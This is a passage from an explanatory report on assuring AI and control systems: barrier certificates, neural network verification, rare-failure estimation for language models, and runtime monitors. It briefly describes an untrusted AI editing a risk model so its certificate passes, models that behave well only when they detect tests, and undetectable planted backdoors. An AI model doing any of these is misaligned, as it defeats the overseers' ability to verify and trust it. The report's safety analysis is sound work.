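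Suppose the car is 50 metres from the wall, travelling at 20 metres per second, and brakes at between 5 and 8 m/s². It needs at most 40 metres to stop. A simple verifier could advance one second at a time and assume that the car travels through each second at the speed it had when that second began. This overstates the distance, so the result is sound. At the weakest braking, the verifier calculates distances of 20, 15, 10 and 5 metres for the four seconds, which add up to 50 metres. The enclosure touches the wall, so the verifier raises a false alarm.

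With half-second steps, the same rule gives 45 metres, which proves that the car stops at least 5 metres short. The proof needed twice as many steps. In general, a verifier can remove false alarms by using smaller steps or tighter shapes, though both require more computation.

### Barrier certificates

An engineer can avoid following the car at all if she finds a suitable function of its state. A *barrier certificate* is a function *B* that meets three conditions:

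> **1.** *B* ≤ 0 in every starting state.
>
> **2.** *B* > 0 in every unsafe state.
>
> **3.** *B* never increases as the system runs.

A system that starts with *B* at or below zero can then never reach a state where *B* is positive, so it can never reach an unsafe state. The states with *B* ≤ 0 form an invariant set.

For a car at distance *d* and speed *v* that brakes fully at 5 m/s² or more, one such function is

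> *B* = *v*²/10 − *d*

At 50 metres and 20 metres per second, *B* is 40 − 50 = −10. When the car touches the wall while moving, *d* is zero and *B* is positive. As the car brakes, *d* shrinks at rate *v*, which raises *B*. But *v*²/10 shrinks at least as fast, so *B* never increases. This proof covers every starting state with *d* ≥ *v*²/10 and has no time limit.

The hard part is finding *B*. Engineers often choose a form for it, such as a polynomial with unknown coefficients, and run an optimiser to find coefficients that meet the conditions. They can also train a neural network to serve as *B*, but then they must verify the network.

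### A certificate for a random process

When outcomes have probabilities, a *supermartingale*, a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value, serves as the barrier. In an invented example, a machine has two unrepaired faults. Each hour, either a new fault appears with probability 0.3 or a technician repairs one with probability 0.7. The operators finish the job and switch the machine off if the number of faults reaches 0, and the machine explodes if it reaches 10.

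The certificate is a function *V* of the number of faults *x*:

> *V*(*x*) = (7/3)^(*x* − 10)

It is never negative, and it equals 1 at the catastrophe, where *x* = 10. One more fault multiplies *V* by 7/3 and one repair multiplies it by 3/7, so after an hour its expected value is the present value times

> 0.3 × 7/3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.7 + 0.3 = 1

The expected value of *V* therefore stays at its starting value, *V*(2) = (3/7)⁸, or about 0.0011. If the machine explodes with probability *p*, explosions contribute *p* × 1 to the expected final value, and the other outcomes contribute at least zero. So *p* is at most about 0.0011.

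The exact risk is slightly lower, because *V* is (3/7)¹⁰, not zero, when the job ends safely. Including that term gives

> *p* + (1 − *p*)(3/7)¹⁰ = (3/7)⁸

and therefore *p* ≈ 0.0009. The certificate overstates the risk by about a fifth, but someone can check it with one line of arithmetic.

The certificate depends on the model. If new faults actually appear with probability 0.4, the multiplier is 0.4 × 7/3 + 0.6 × 3/7, or about 1.19. *V* then grows on average, so the certificate no longer applies, and the real risk is about 0.022, twenty times the old bound. If the engineer knows only that the probability is *at most* 0.4, she can use (3/2)^(*x* − 10) instead. The expected value of this function never rises for any probability up to 0.4, even if the probability changes from hour to hour. The new function gives a bound of about 0.039.

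The result depends even more on when the run ends. Suppose the operators leave the machine running when it has no faults, so a new fault can take the count from 0 back to 1. Whatever the count, the chance that the next ten changes are all new faults is at least 0.3¹⁰, about 1 in 170,000. This chance recurs for as long as the machine runs, so the machine is certain to explode eventually, after about 12,500 hours on average.

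| Process, starting from 2 faults | Does *V* still qualify? | Risk of explosion |
|---|---|---|
| up with probability 0.3, ends at 0 | yes, with a bound of 0.0011 | 0.0009 |
| up with probability 0.4, ends at 0 | no, *V* grows on average | 0.022 |
| up with probability 0.3, bounces back from 0 | no, *V* grows at 0 | 1 in the long run |

The engineer can still bound the risk for a limited period. Each bounce raises *V* by about 0.00028, so over 100 hours the risk is at most 0.0011 + 100 × 0.00028, or about 0.029.

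### Why an untrusted AI may write the certificate

A program can check the certificate for the machine using only the eleven values of *V* from 0 to 10. It confirms that none is negative, that *V*(10) is at least 1, and that the expected next value is no higher than the current one at each count from 1 to 9. The program is a few lines long, and the check doesn't depend on how *V* was found.

A hostile AI could therefore propose the values without making the bound invalid. Any function that passes every check is at least as high as the true risk everywhere, so the AI can make the bound too high to be useful but never too low. If it claims a risk of 0.0001 from two faults, at least one of the checks will fail.

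The same holds for logical proofs, where a checker confirms that each line follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule. Dalrymple and colleagues note that people can write such a checker in a few hundred lines of code. That is short enough for people to read and test, so they don't have to understand the proof itself, and a machine-checked proof at level 9 is as trustworthy as a readable one at level 10.

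This works only if the AI can't alter the checker, the model or the specification. An AI that can edit the model could change 0.4 to 0.3 and supply a valid certificate.

### How to verify a neural network

Many neural networks consist mainly of units called ReLUs. Each one multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds them up, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Suppose a lane-keeping network receives *x*, a car's position in metres relative to the middle of its lane, from −1 on the left to 1 on the right. The network has two ReLUs, which compute max(0, *x*) and max(0, −*x*), and it outputs their sum as how hard to steer back. The specification is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

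*Constraint solving* searches for an input that breaks this rule. Once the solver fixes which units are on and which are off, the network reduces to a linear formula that standard methods can handle. With only the first unit on, the output is *x*, and with only the second on, it is −*x*. Neither can exceed 1. Both units can be on, or both off, only at *x* = 0, where the output is zero. No case breaks the rule, so the network satisfies it. But the number of cases doubles with every unit, and 300 units give about 10⁹⁰.

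*Bound propagation* passes ranges through the network instead. Each unit outputs something between 0 and 1, so the sum lies between 0 and 2. This is sound but too loose to prove the limit of 1.5, because it ignores the fact that both units depend on the same *x*. The verifier can split the range at zero and treat each half separately, which gives a maximum of 1. Or it can bound each unit by a straight line:

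> max(0, *x*) ≤ (1 + *x*)/2 and max(0, −*x*) ≤ (1 − *x*)/2

When it adds the two lines, *x* cancels and the maximum is again 1, without any splitting.

Real verifiers use the same idea in many dimensions. They often enclose the possible values in a *zonotope*, the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding fixed directions, each scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), a network's linear steps can act on a zonotope directly, while each nonlinear step needs a linear approximation and an interval that bounds the error. The method is sound, according to *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026), if the new shape at every step contains all the true outputs. The network then satisfies the property if every point in the final shape does.

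### From 300 units to 138 million parameters

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers had stored its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, and a prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. Each has 300 ReLUs, while earlier dedicated verifiers had handled networks with only 10 to 20 hidden units.

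Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, extended a standard method for linear problems to these networks. Their solver temporarily allows a unit's output to be inconsistent with its input, repairs the mismatch, and splits into cases only when repairs keep failing. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. In 171 tests, each of one property on one network, the solver proved the property in 130, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. It proved, for example, that 42 of the networks never advise "clear of conflict" in certain situations where the intruder is directly ahead.

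Most of the counterexamples showed behaviour that Katz and colleagues judged acceptable. In one, a network's output differed from the original table, and they planned to fix this by retraining the network. The proofs cover only the networks' advice, so a further proof would be needed to show that aircraft following it don't collide.

The same networks are now an easy test. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu questions, with a limit of about two minutes per question. One of the properties had taken Reluplex about 110 hours across 41 networks. Across the main track, the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 questions, proving 1,982 properties and finding 1,182 counterexamples. It combines straight-line bounds with splitting and runs on graphics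 processors.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Kind of property | Result for the winning tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability certificate | 275 | a certificate's conditions hold throughout a region | 68 proved, 12 refuted, of 80 |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | a certificate's conditions hold throughout the state space | 6 proved, 6 refuted, of 12 |
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | all points near a sentence get the same label | 418 proved, 662 refuted, of 1,080 |
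| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | correct advice throughout a range of encounters | 139 proved, 47 refuted, of 186 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | slight changes to a picture don't change its label | 123 proved, of 200 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | small changes to a picture don't change its label | 18 proved, of 18 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how much a proof about it covers. Each VGG16 proof covers only one photograph and small changes to it, in some cases to a single pixel. The proofs about certificates are closer to what a safety guarantee needs, because they cover every state in a region. But they concern systems with only two to six state variables, and the drone proof uses a small network trained to approximate the real equations of motion.

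The sentence classifiers have a similar gap. They flag requests for medical advice, or questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. A separate language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proofs cover only the classifier that takes those numbers as input. Nothing guarantees that every rewording of a sentence maps to a point inside the verified region.

Verifiers can also be wrong. A tool that finds a counterexample must produce it, so the organisers can check it by running the network. Tools don't have to show their proofs, however, so the organisers detect a false claim of proof only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 wrong or unsupported answers from the tool in fourth place and one from the winner. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions about the small transformers, while the winner reported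 123. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a tool that always answered "proved" would also have got a perfect score. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere. The organisers hope eventually to require a checkable proof whenever a tool answers "proved".

Even correct proofs usually assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues restored their equations when rounding errors built up, but said this did not guarantee soundness. A counterexample very near the limit can appear or disappear depending on which machine runs the network.

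### Transformers and frontier models

Language models are transformers, which combine their inputs in more complicated ways than ReLUs do. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and label about 60 per cent of pictures correctly. Their designers replaced one standard component to make them easier to verify. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists the same transformers and the same largest network, so the competition's maximum sizes didn't grow in a year. Some of its image generators are larger and also use transformers, but only five of their inputs vary.

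Researchers have proved a few properties of parts of real language models. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) studied GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters in its smallest version. It tried to prove that observations about where the model directs its attention on one input also hold for all very similar inputs. In the second of the model's twelve layers, its method certified 47.9 per cent of one type of query for a tiny change to the input, compared with 0.2 per cent for an older method. This is progress on a hard problem, but it is far from a proof about what the model will write.

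Frontier models are much larger. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG16 and 13 million times as many as the small vision transformers. The properties people want are also broader, since "no input leads to dangerous instructions" covers every possible text, not just inputs close to one example. *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that guarantees for large language models concern things such as a filter around the model, a distribution of prompts or a record of actions, not the worst-case behaviour of the transformer itself. *Formal Methods for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026) reviewed 46 studies published between 2020 and mid-2025 and found that scaling to large, complex models remains a gap.

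### Limits that remain with a perfect model

Some difficulties would remain even if the world model were exactly right. The most general comes from a theorem Henry Rice published in 1953. If a property of what programs do holds for some programs but not others, no algorithm can decide correctly for every program whether it has that property.

For any program *P*, we can build a lift controller that runs *P* first and, if *P* finishes, starts the car with its doors open. The controller is safe exactly when *P* runs for ever. A verifier that always gave the right answer could therefore tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so no such verifier can exist.

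The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it is still possible to prove things about a particular program, as the lift's controller shows. A sound verifier may also return "unknown", and a regulator can treat that result as a rejection. The developer then has to build a system simple enough to prove safe, or supply the certificate herself. Any such verifier will reject some safe systems.

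Rice's theorem also assumes unlimited time and memory. A neural network that performs a fixed number of steps always finishes, and a verifier can in principle settle any question about its ReLUs by trying every case, but this can take too long. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is *NP-complete*, which means that a fast method for all of them would also give a fast method for thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

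For one benchmark in the competition, the designer converted logical formulas like those in the earlier example of catastrophic inputs into small networks. Each network violates its specification exactly when some input satisfies its formula, so a verifier that was fast on every network built this way could quickly determine whether any such formula can be satisfied. Even so, four tools gave the correct answer for all 100 networks in the benchmark, which encoded formulas with up to 100 variables. NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and particular networks can be much easier to verify.

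This hardness weakens the claim that proofs are easy to check, because each line takes little time to check but a proof may have an enormous number of lines. A counterexample is always short, since it is a single input, but computer scientists widely believe that for some safe networks, every proof that no counterexample exists is exponentially long. A more intelligent AI could not shorten such a proof, although it might design a different network that has a short proof.

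### AI and the cost of proof

Even when a short enough proof exists, someone has to write it. Dalrymple and colleagues wrote in 2024 that strong guarantees were very expensive even for simple properties of software, because they required highly specialised labour. They proposed training an AI to do this work. It would learn only mathematics and computer science and interact only with a theorem prover, so it would know little about the outside world and have no way to act on it.

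AI can already write competitive verifiers. Two researchers used Anthropic's coding assistant over two months to build Vibecheck, which came second in the 2026 competition. It settled 3,108 questions in the main track, 56 fewer than the winner, with no recorded errors.

Making proofs easier to produce helps only when a proof exists. Training a network doesn't produce an argument that it is safe, and often the property to be proved is false. The winning tool refuted 61 per cent of the properties it was asked to check in sentence classifiers, although their designers had trained them to resist such failures. Better provers would find those counterexamples faster, but guaranteeing the properties would require a different network.

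Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, though this makes them perform somewhat worse. Ladner and colleagues describe one such network that sorts small pictures into ten categories. It is right 57 per cent of the time, while ordinary networks exceed 90 per cent on the same pictures. For 35 per cent of the pictures, a verifier could prove that the network's answer is right and stays right when every pixel changes by up to 3 per cent of its range.

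## Estimating the chance of rare catastrophic behaviour without a proof

Nobody can yet prove that a large language model will never write dangerous instructions, but its developers can test it and estimate how often it will fail. How much assurance a good result gives depends on where the method ranks among the eleven levels of verifier that Dalrymple and colleagues describe.

### From ad hoc tests to a sound bound

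The examples below apply the levels to a hospital chatbot that must never suggest more than the maximum dose of a drug.

| Level | What the verifier does | For the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives no quantitative guarantee | the developer vouches for it |
| 1 | Runs ad hoc tests | staff ask whatever occurs to them |
| 2 | Runs a standard set of tests | every chatbot on the market answers the same 1,000 questions |
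| 3 | Fills in test templates at random | "How much of drug A for a patient weighing B?" |
| 4 | Uses each answer to choose the next test (black-box fuzzing) | a tool rewords the questions that came closest to an overdose |
| 5 | Also looks at the system's internal states (white-box fuzzing) | the tool seeks questions that activate parts of the network that earlier tests left idle |
| 6 | Searches in a way that would cover every input if it ran for ever | random questions of every possible wording |
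| 7 | Combines levels 5 and 6 | the same search, starting where an overdose seems likeliest |
| 8 | Adds a formula for how much the search has covered so far | after a week, the developer knows what share of questions remains |
| 9 | Gives a sound bound on the probability of failure | a proof that at most one answer in a million suggests an overdose |
| 10 | Gives the same bound with a proof that people can read | the hospital's engineers can follow the proof themselves |

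Dalrymple and colleagues say that a strong guarantee needs level 8 or higher. Their definition of a guaranteed safe system seems to include levels 6 and 7 too, because it also allows an estimate that converges as the computation continues. This is a generous standard for language models, which read text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷⁰ different questions of 100 tokens, so a search that would eventually cover them all will have covered almost none by the time the developer has to decide whether to release the chatbot.

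At level 8, the developer at least knows what share of the possible questions the search has not covered. If it has covered 99 per cent of them without finding an overdose, at most 1 per cent can cause one. But the failure rate in use could be much higher than 1 per cent if doctors mostly ask questions the search has not covered.

### What a clean test record shows

Ordinary testing can also give a numerical limit. Suppose that each run fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* runs in a row are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 per cent:

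> (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If the real failure rate were above 3/*n*, fewer than one in twenty such series of tests would produce no failures. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below 3/*n*.

| Clean runs | Limit on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a billion uses |
|---|---|---|
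| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30 million |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in a million | 3,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

Three billion runs are expensive, and someone or something has to judge every one. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99.9 per cent takes only 2.3 times as many runs, while lowering the limit tenfold takes ten times as many. A single failure raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*. If the developer then repairs the fault, the result is a new system, and the earlier clean runs count as evidence about it only if the repair changed nothing else.

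People easily read too much into a test record with no failures. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver intervening, and conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37 per cent chance of completing a million miles without a failure, so the test supports their conclusion with 63 per cent confidence. Reaching 95 per cent confidence would take three million miles without a failure.

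### Where the rule stops working

The 3/*n* rule assumes that the trials are independent draws from the situations the system will meet. Suppose the 10,000 runs consist of 100 questions, each asked 100 times. The developer then has plenty of evidence about those 100 questions, but little about others that users might ask. Even small differences between questions can greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had one language model reword harmful requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model under test. One request was for ways to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. The estimated chance that Phi-4, an open-weight model, would give a harmful answer was 5 in a trillion for the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst rewording.

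The rule also assumes that conditions stay the same after the test. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people may drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they are used to them, so the million clean miles would no longer apply. Chatbots face users who deliberately look for failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, and users found ways round its safeguards within a day of its release.

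Finally, the system must behave the same way whether or not someone is testing it. A model that can recognise a test and behaves well only during tests will pass any number of them. Three billion test runs without a failure would then limit its failure rate in tests but not in use. Cryptographic results also show that a model can contain planted behaviour that no feasible amount of testing will reveal.

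### Importance sampling

Several newer methods estimate probabilities much lower than 3/*n* from the same number of runs, but the real failure rate may be higher than their estimates.

*Importance sampling* tests a model on inputs chosen to make failures more common, then corrects the estimate for how much rarer those inputs are in normal use. Suppose that one input in a million contains a certain word, and that the model fails on a tenth of those inputs and no others. The real failure rate is one in ten million. A tester who suspects the word puts it into half of 1,000 test inputs and sees about 50 failures. Inputs with the word are 500,000 times as common in the tests as in normal use, so each failure counts as 1/500,000 of a failure. The estimated failure rate is 50/500,000/1,000, or one in ten million, which matches the real rate.

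If a second, equally rare word causes just as many failures and the tester doesn't know about it, the real rate is two in ten million. In about 19,999 of every 20,000 series of tests, the second word never comes up, and the estimate is on average half the real rate. In the remaining one, the word comes up by chance, and the estimate is thousands of times too high. Statisticians call the method unbiased because the average over all series is correct, but a tester who runs one series will almost certainly get a figure that is too low.

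Wu and Hilton (2024) set up the standard test of such methods in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of Python code or Spanish words. The "failure" was a harmless event, the model predicting one particular token as the next one. They ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text to find the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method then had to estimate these probabilities with about 65,000 runs, too few for most of the events to occur even once in ordinary sampling.

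The paper tests two versions of importance sampling. One adjusts the probability of each token in the input separately, favouring tokens that make the target output more likely. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

### Extrapolating from internal activations

Importance sampling has to find inputs that cause the failure, which may be impossible. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code made from the input. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a chosen code, but the probability of that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

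They therefore also tried methods that use the *activations*, the numbers inside the network as it runs. The main method records the activations just before the output in each of the 65,000 runs and splits each record into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part to make about 4.3 billion artificial records, and counts how many would produce the target token. This works if the two parts vary independently. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and uses the curve's tail to estimate the probability that the target token scores highest.

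The table shows the factor by which each method was typically wrong, calculated from the average squared errors that Wu and Hilton report.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Importance sampling, token by token | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Recombined activations | 7 | 9 | 9 |
| Fitted bell curve | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| The same answer for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |

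Recombining the activations gave worse estimates than importance sampling even with many more runs, so the assumption of independence must have been at fault. The figures also overstate every method's accuracy, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer who needs an estimate would not know.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) repeated the comparison without this adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no triggering input and estimated the probability as zero, which is a dangerous mistake in a safety test. Recombining activations overestimated the probabilities, most of all for the rarest tokens.

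Parulekar and Liu's method breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. If a tenth of the activations come within a certain distance of producing the target token, a tenth of those come closer still, and so on for nine steps, the probability is one in a billion, but the tester never has to find anything rarer than one in ten at any step. The results were less biased than those from the older method, which recombines activations, but varied more from token to token. Parulekar and Liu judge that a cautious auditor might still prefer the older method because it tends to overestimate the probability. They also warn that the activations their method finds may not correspond to any real text, that nobody has tested it on models of modern size, and that its estimates are not certified bounds.

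Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to five open-weight chat models to estimate how often a model's partly random choice of words leads to a harmful answer to a fixed question. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of the requests.

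To make harmful answers more common, they shifted the model's activations in a direction associated with compliance, sampled from this less safe version, and reweighted the answers. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, and the results generally matched estimates from ordinary sampling that used 10 to 20 times as many samples. The comparison used 10,000 ordinary samples per question, so it can't confirm much smaller probabilities, including the 5 in a trillion for Phi-4. Each estimate also depends on another language model to judge which answers are harmful, and that judge could miss harm produced by a capable model.

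### Extrapolating from the worst of many samples

A developer may care less about one question than about the worst of the millions that users will ask. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the chance of a harmful answer for each question in a small test set, then use the highest of these chances to project how the maximum will grow as users ask more questions.

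They rely on *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that predicts record floods from shorter histories. It suggests that the logarithm of the highest chance should shrink towards zero by a constant factor each time the number of questions grows tenfold. Suppose, with invented figures, that this factor is one half:

| Questions | Highest chance of a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
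| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 questions once would almost certainly see nothing wrong, even though the trend suggests serious trouble at 100,000 questions. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

The researchers tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and versions of both from before safety training, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the highest chance that any single question in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 would produce such instructions. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time, and were too low 34 per cent of the time. They were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average, compared with about 250 for a simpler method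 that fits a curve to all the questions.

To save computation, most of these experiments measured the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence of instructions, rather than any harmful answer. A smaller experiment that sampled repeatedly from Claude 3.5 Haiku had much lower errors. None of the experiments tested the assumption that matters most for safety, that users after release will ask the same kinds of questions as the testers. Someone who adapts his questions to the model's weaknesses violates this assumption, so the forecast is not a bound on the risk.

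### Calculating failure rates from the network's structure

The Alignment Research Center wants to avoid sampling where possible by working out the failure rate from the network's structure. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. If the network's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of all three is one in 10¹⁸. About three million samples are enough to estimate the three separate probabilities, while direct sampling would take about 10¹⁸.

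This calculation is valid only if the three conditions are independent. If a common cause produces all three together once in ten million runs, the catastrophe is 100 billion times as likely as calculated, and three million samples would probably include no cases of it. Assuming independence in that case would be the same mistake as overlooking the flood that disables both of the lift's brakes.

The Alignment Research Center conjectures that every network has an explanation of its structure from which an algorithm can deduce estimates of average outputs at least as accurate as those from sampling in the same time. The explanation would be at most a constant factor longer than the network's own description, and people might not be able to read it. The researchers hope that the algorithm would do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have a lot of structure.

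So far, researchers have managed to estimate a network's average output without running it for simple networks with random weights, before any training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with a bell curve that describes the inputs. Their algorithm calculates approximately how each layer changes the distribution, including the main ways in which the result departs from a bell curve. They proved that, when the network is wide enough and the required accuracy is high enough, the algorithm reaches a given average error faster than sampling by a factor equal to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the computation that sampling did.

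The algorithm does even better on rare events. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports errors sometimes under 30 per cent for probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could reach with similar computation. The theorem limits the squared error in estimating a network's average output, but only on average across random networks. The estimate for a particular network could still be badly wrong, so the theorem is not a safety bound. Training also creates patterns that the algorithm doesn't track, and the Alignment Research Center expects extending the algorithm to trained networks to be much harder.

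The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an eventual plan to estimate how often a model will cause a catastrophe and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Such training could also favour models whose risk the estimator understates, just as training for few complaints favoured the reassuring chatbot. The plan therefore requires an estimator that stays accurate during this training, and nobody has built one.

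### Present practice

Developers have no agreed method for quantifying catastrophic risk from AI. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks them to use "state of the art" risk modelling methods, but Jackson and colleagues report that there is no consensus on what these are. Most analysis of catastrophic AI risk remains qualitative. In one framework that Jackson and colleagues describe, assessors trace how each harm could come about and then place the risk in a broad band, because there are no failure records from which to calculate a probability.

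The usual tests are also small. Jones and colleagues put a typical test set at hundreds to thousands of questions, while deployed models answer billions a day. By the 3/*n* rule, 1,000 answers without a failure could still mean up to three million failures in a billion uses, even if the questions were a fair sample of real ones. According to Angell and colleagues, existing evaluations also sample only one or a few answers to each question, although some harmful answers appeared only after 10,000 or more samples.

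Developers also rely on red-teamers, people who try to provoke a model into failing. Dalrymple and colleagues observed in 2024 that red-teaming can expose faults for the developer to fix, or give a reason not to release the model. If the red-teamers find nothing, the 3/*n* rule doesn't apply, because their attempts are not a random sample of real use. A more skilful attacker might also still succeed.

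## Checking actions while the system runs

A check during operation has to cover only one state and one proposed action at a time, while a test or proof of a whole system has to cover every input the system might receive. An engineer who can't predict how a driving network will respond to every possible camera image may still be able to work out whether accelerating now, 43 metres from a wall, would make a crash unavoidable.

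That calculation uses the car's distance, speed and brakes, and nothing about the network. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that such a check therefore gets no harder to verify as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to verify it again when they change the controller. The check is also simpler than the controller because it ignores goals other than safety, such as arriving on time.

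The advantage depends on being able to predict what one action will do. A formula is enough for the car, but checking a chatbot's answer still requires a model of the person who reads it.

### A main controller, a monitor and a backup

Safety engineers often use the *Simplex architecture*, which has three parts. The main controller is capable but unverified. The backup controller is simple, and engineers have proved that it keeps the system in the safe set, the states from which catastrophe is still avoidable. The monitor uses the safe set to determine at each step whether the backup must take over.

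Suppose the car's brakes deliver between 5 and 8 m/s², so that it needs up to *v*²/10 metres to stop, and the backup is full braking. Ten times a second, the network proposes an action. The monitor calculates the worst state the car could be in a tenth of a second later, and compares the remaining distance with *v*²/10. *A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) gives the general rule:

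> action taken = the proposed action, if the predicted next state is in the safe set; otherwise, the backup's action

At 43 metres from the wall and 20 metres per second, the rule separates two proposals that look much alike:

| Proposal | State 0.1 s later | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| hold the speed | 41.0 m away at 20 m/s | 40.0 m | allowed |
| accelerate at 3 m/s² | 41.0 m away at 20.3 m/s | 41.2 m | the car brakes instead |

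The proof that the car never hits the wall has the same two steps as the proof for the lift. First, the car starts in the safe set. Second, at each moment the car either takes a proposed action that leads to another safe state or brakes, and the barrier certificate in the section on proofs showed that braking never takes it out of the set. The proof holds whatever the network proposes. The monitor must check the state one step ahead, because at 39 metres the backup may no longer be able to stop the car in time.

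The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in an F-16 while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Hobbs and colleagues recount that its automatic ground collision avoidance system detected the coming crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

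For an aircraft among mountains, there may be no formula for the safe set. The monitor can instead simulate the proposed action followed by the backup manoeuvre, and allow the action only if the whole path is safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) proved that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup is safe. In one of their case studies, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks avoided collisions even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

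*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the Simplex architecture for machines with learned components because nobody can yet verify such systems completely. The architecture's guarantee still depends on a model, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it fails if the real system deviates significantly from that model. They also warn that a monitor does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

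### Shields for systems that learn by trial and error

In *reinforcement learning*, an agent tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Without safeguards, it has to make dangerous mistakes before it can learn to avoid them. A *shield* acts as both the monitor and the backup, during training and afterwards. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a shield as a controller that is built from a formal specification and overrides a proposed action only if the action would violate that specification. Designers usually compute the shield by treating safety as a game against the environment, as in the backward calculations described earlier. The safe set consists of the states from which the agent can always win.

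The shield needs a model, but only of what matters for safety. *RECREG* (2026) calls this model the *safety abstraction*. If an agent has to cross a room with pools of lava, the abstraction must include the lava and how far the agent can slip, but it can leave out the goal.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a shield in a simulated world of this kind. The agent earned 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. With the accepted risk set at 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000, the shield kept the agent a minimum distance from the lava, and the agent earned high rewards early in training with few violations. Without a shield, the agent learned to earn a reasonable reward but kept slipping into the lava throughout training. In a second test, where an opponent chased the agent, the unshielded agent never learned to escape and its reward stayed low. The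 shield improved performance in these tests because the agent did not have to discover the dangers for itself.

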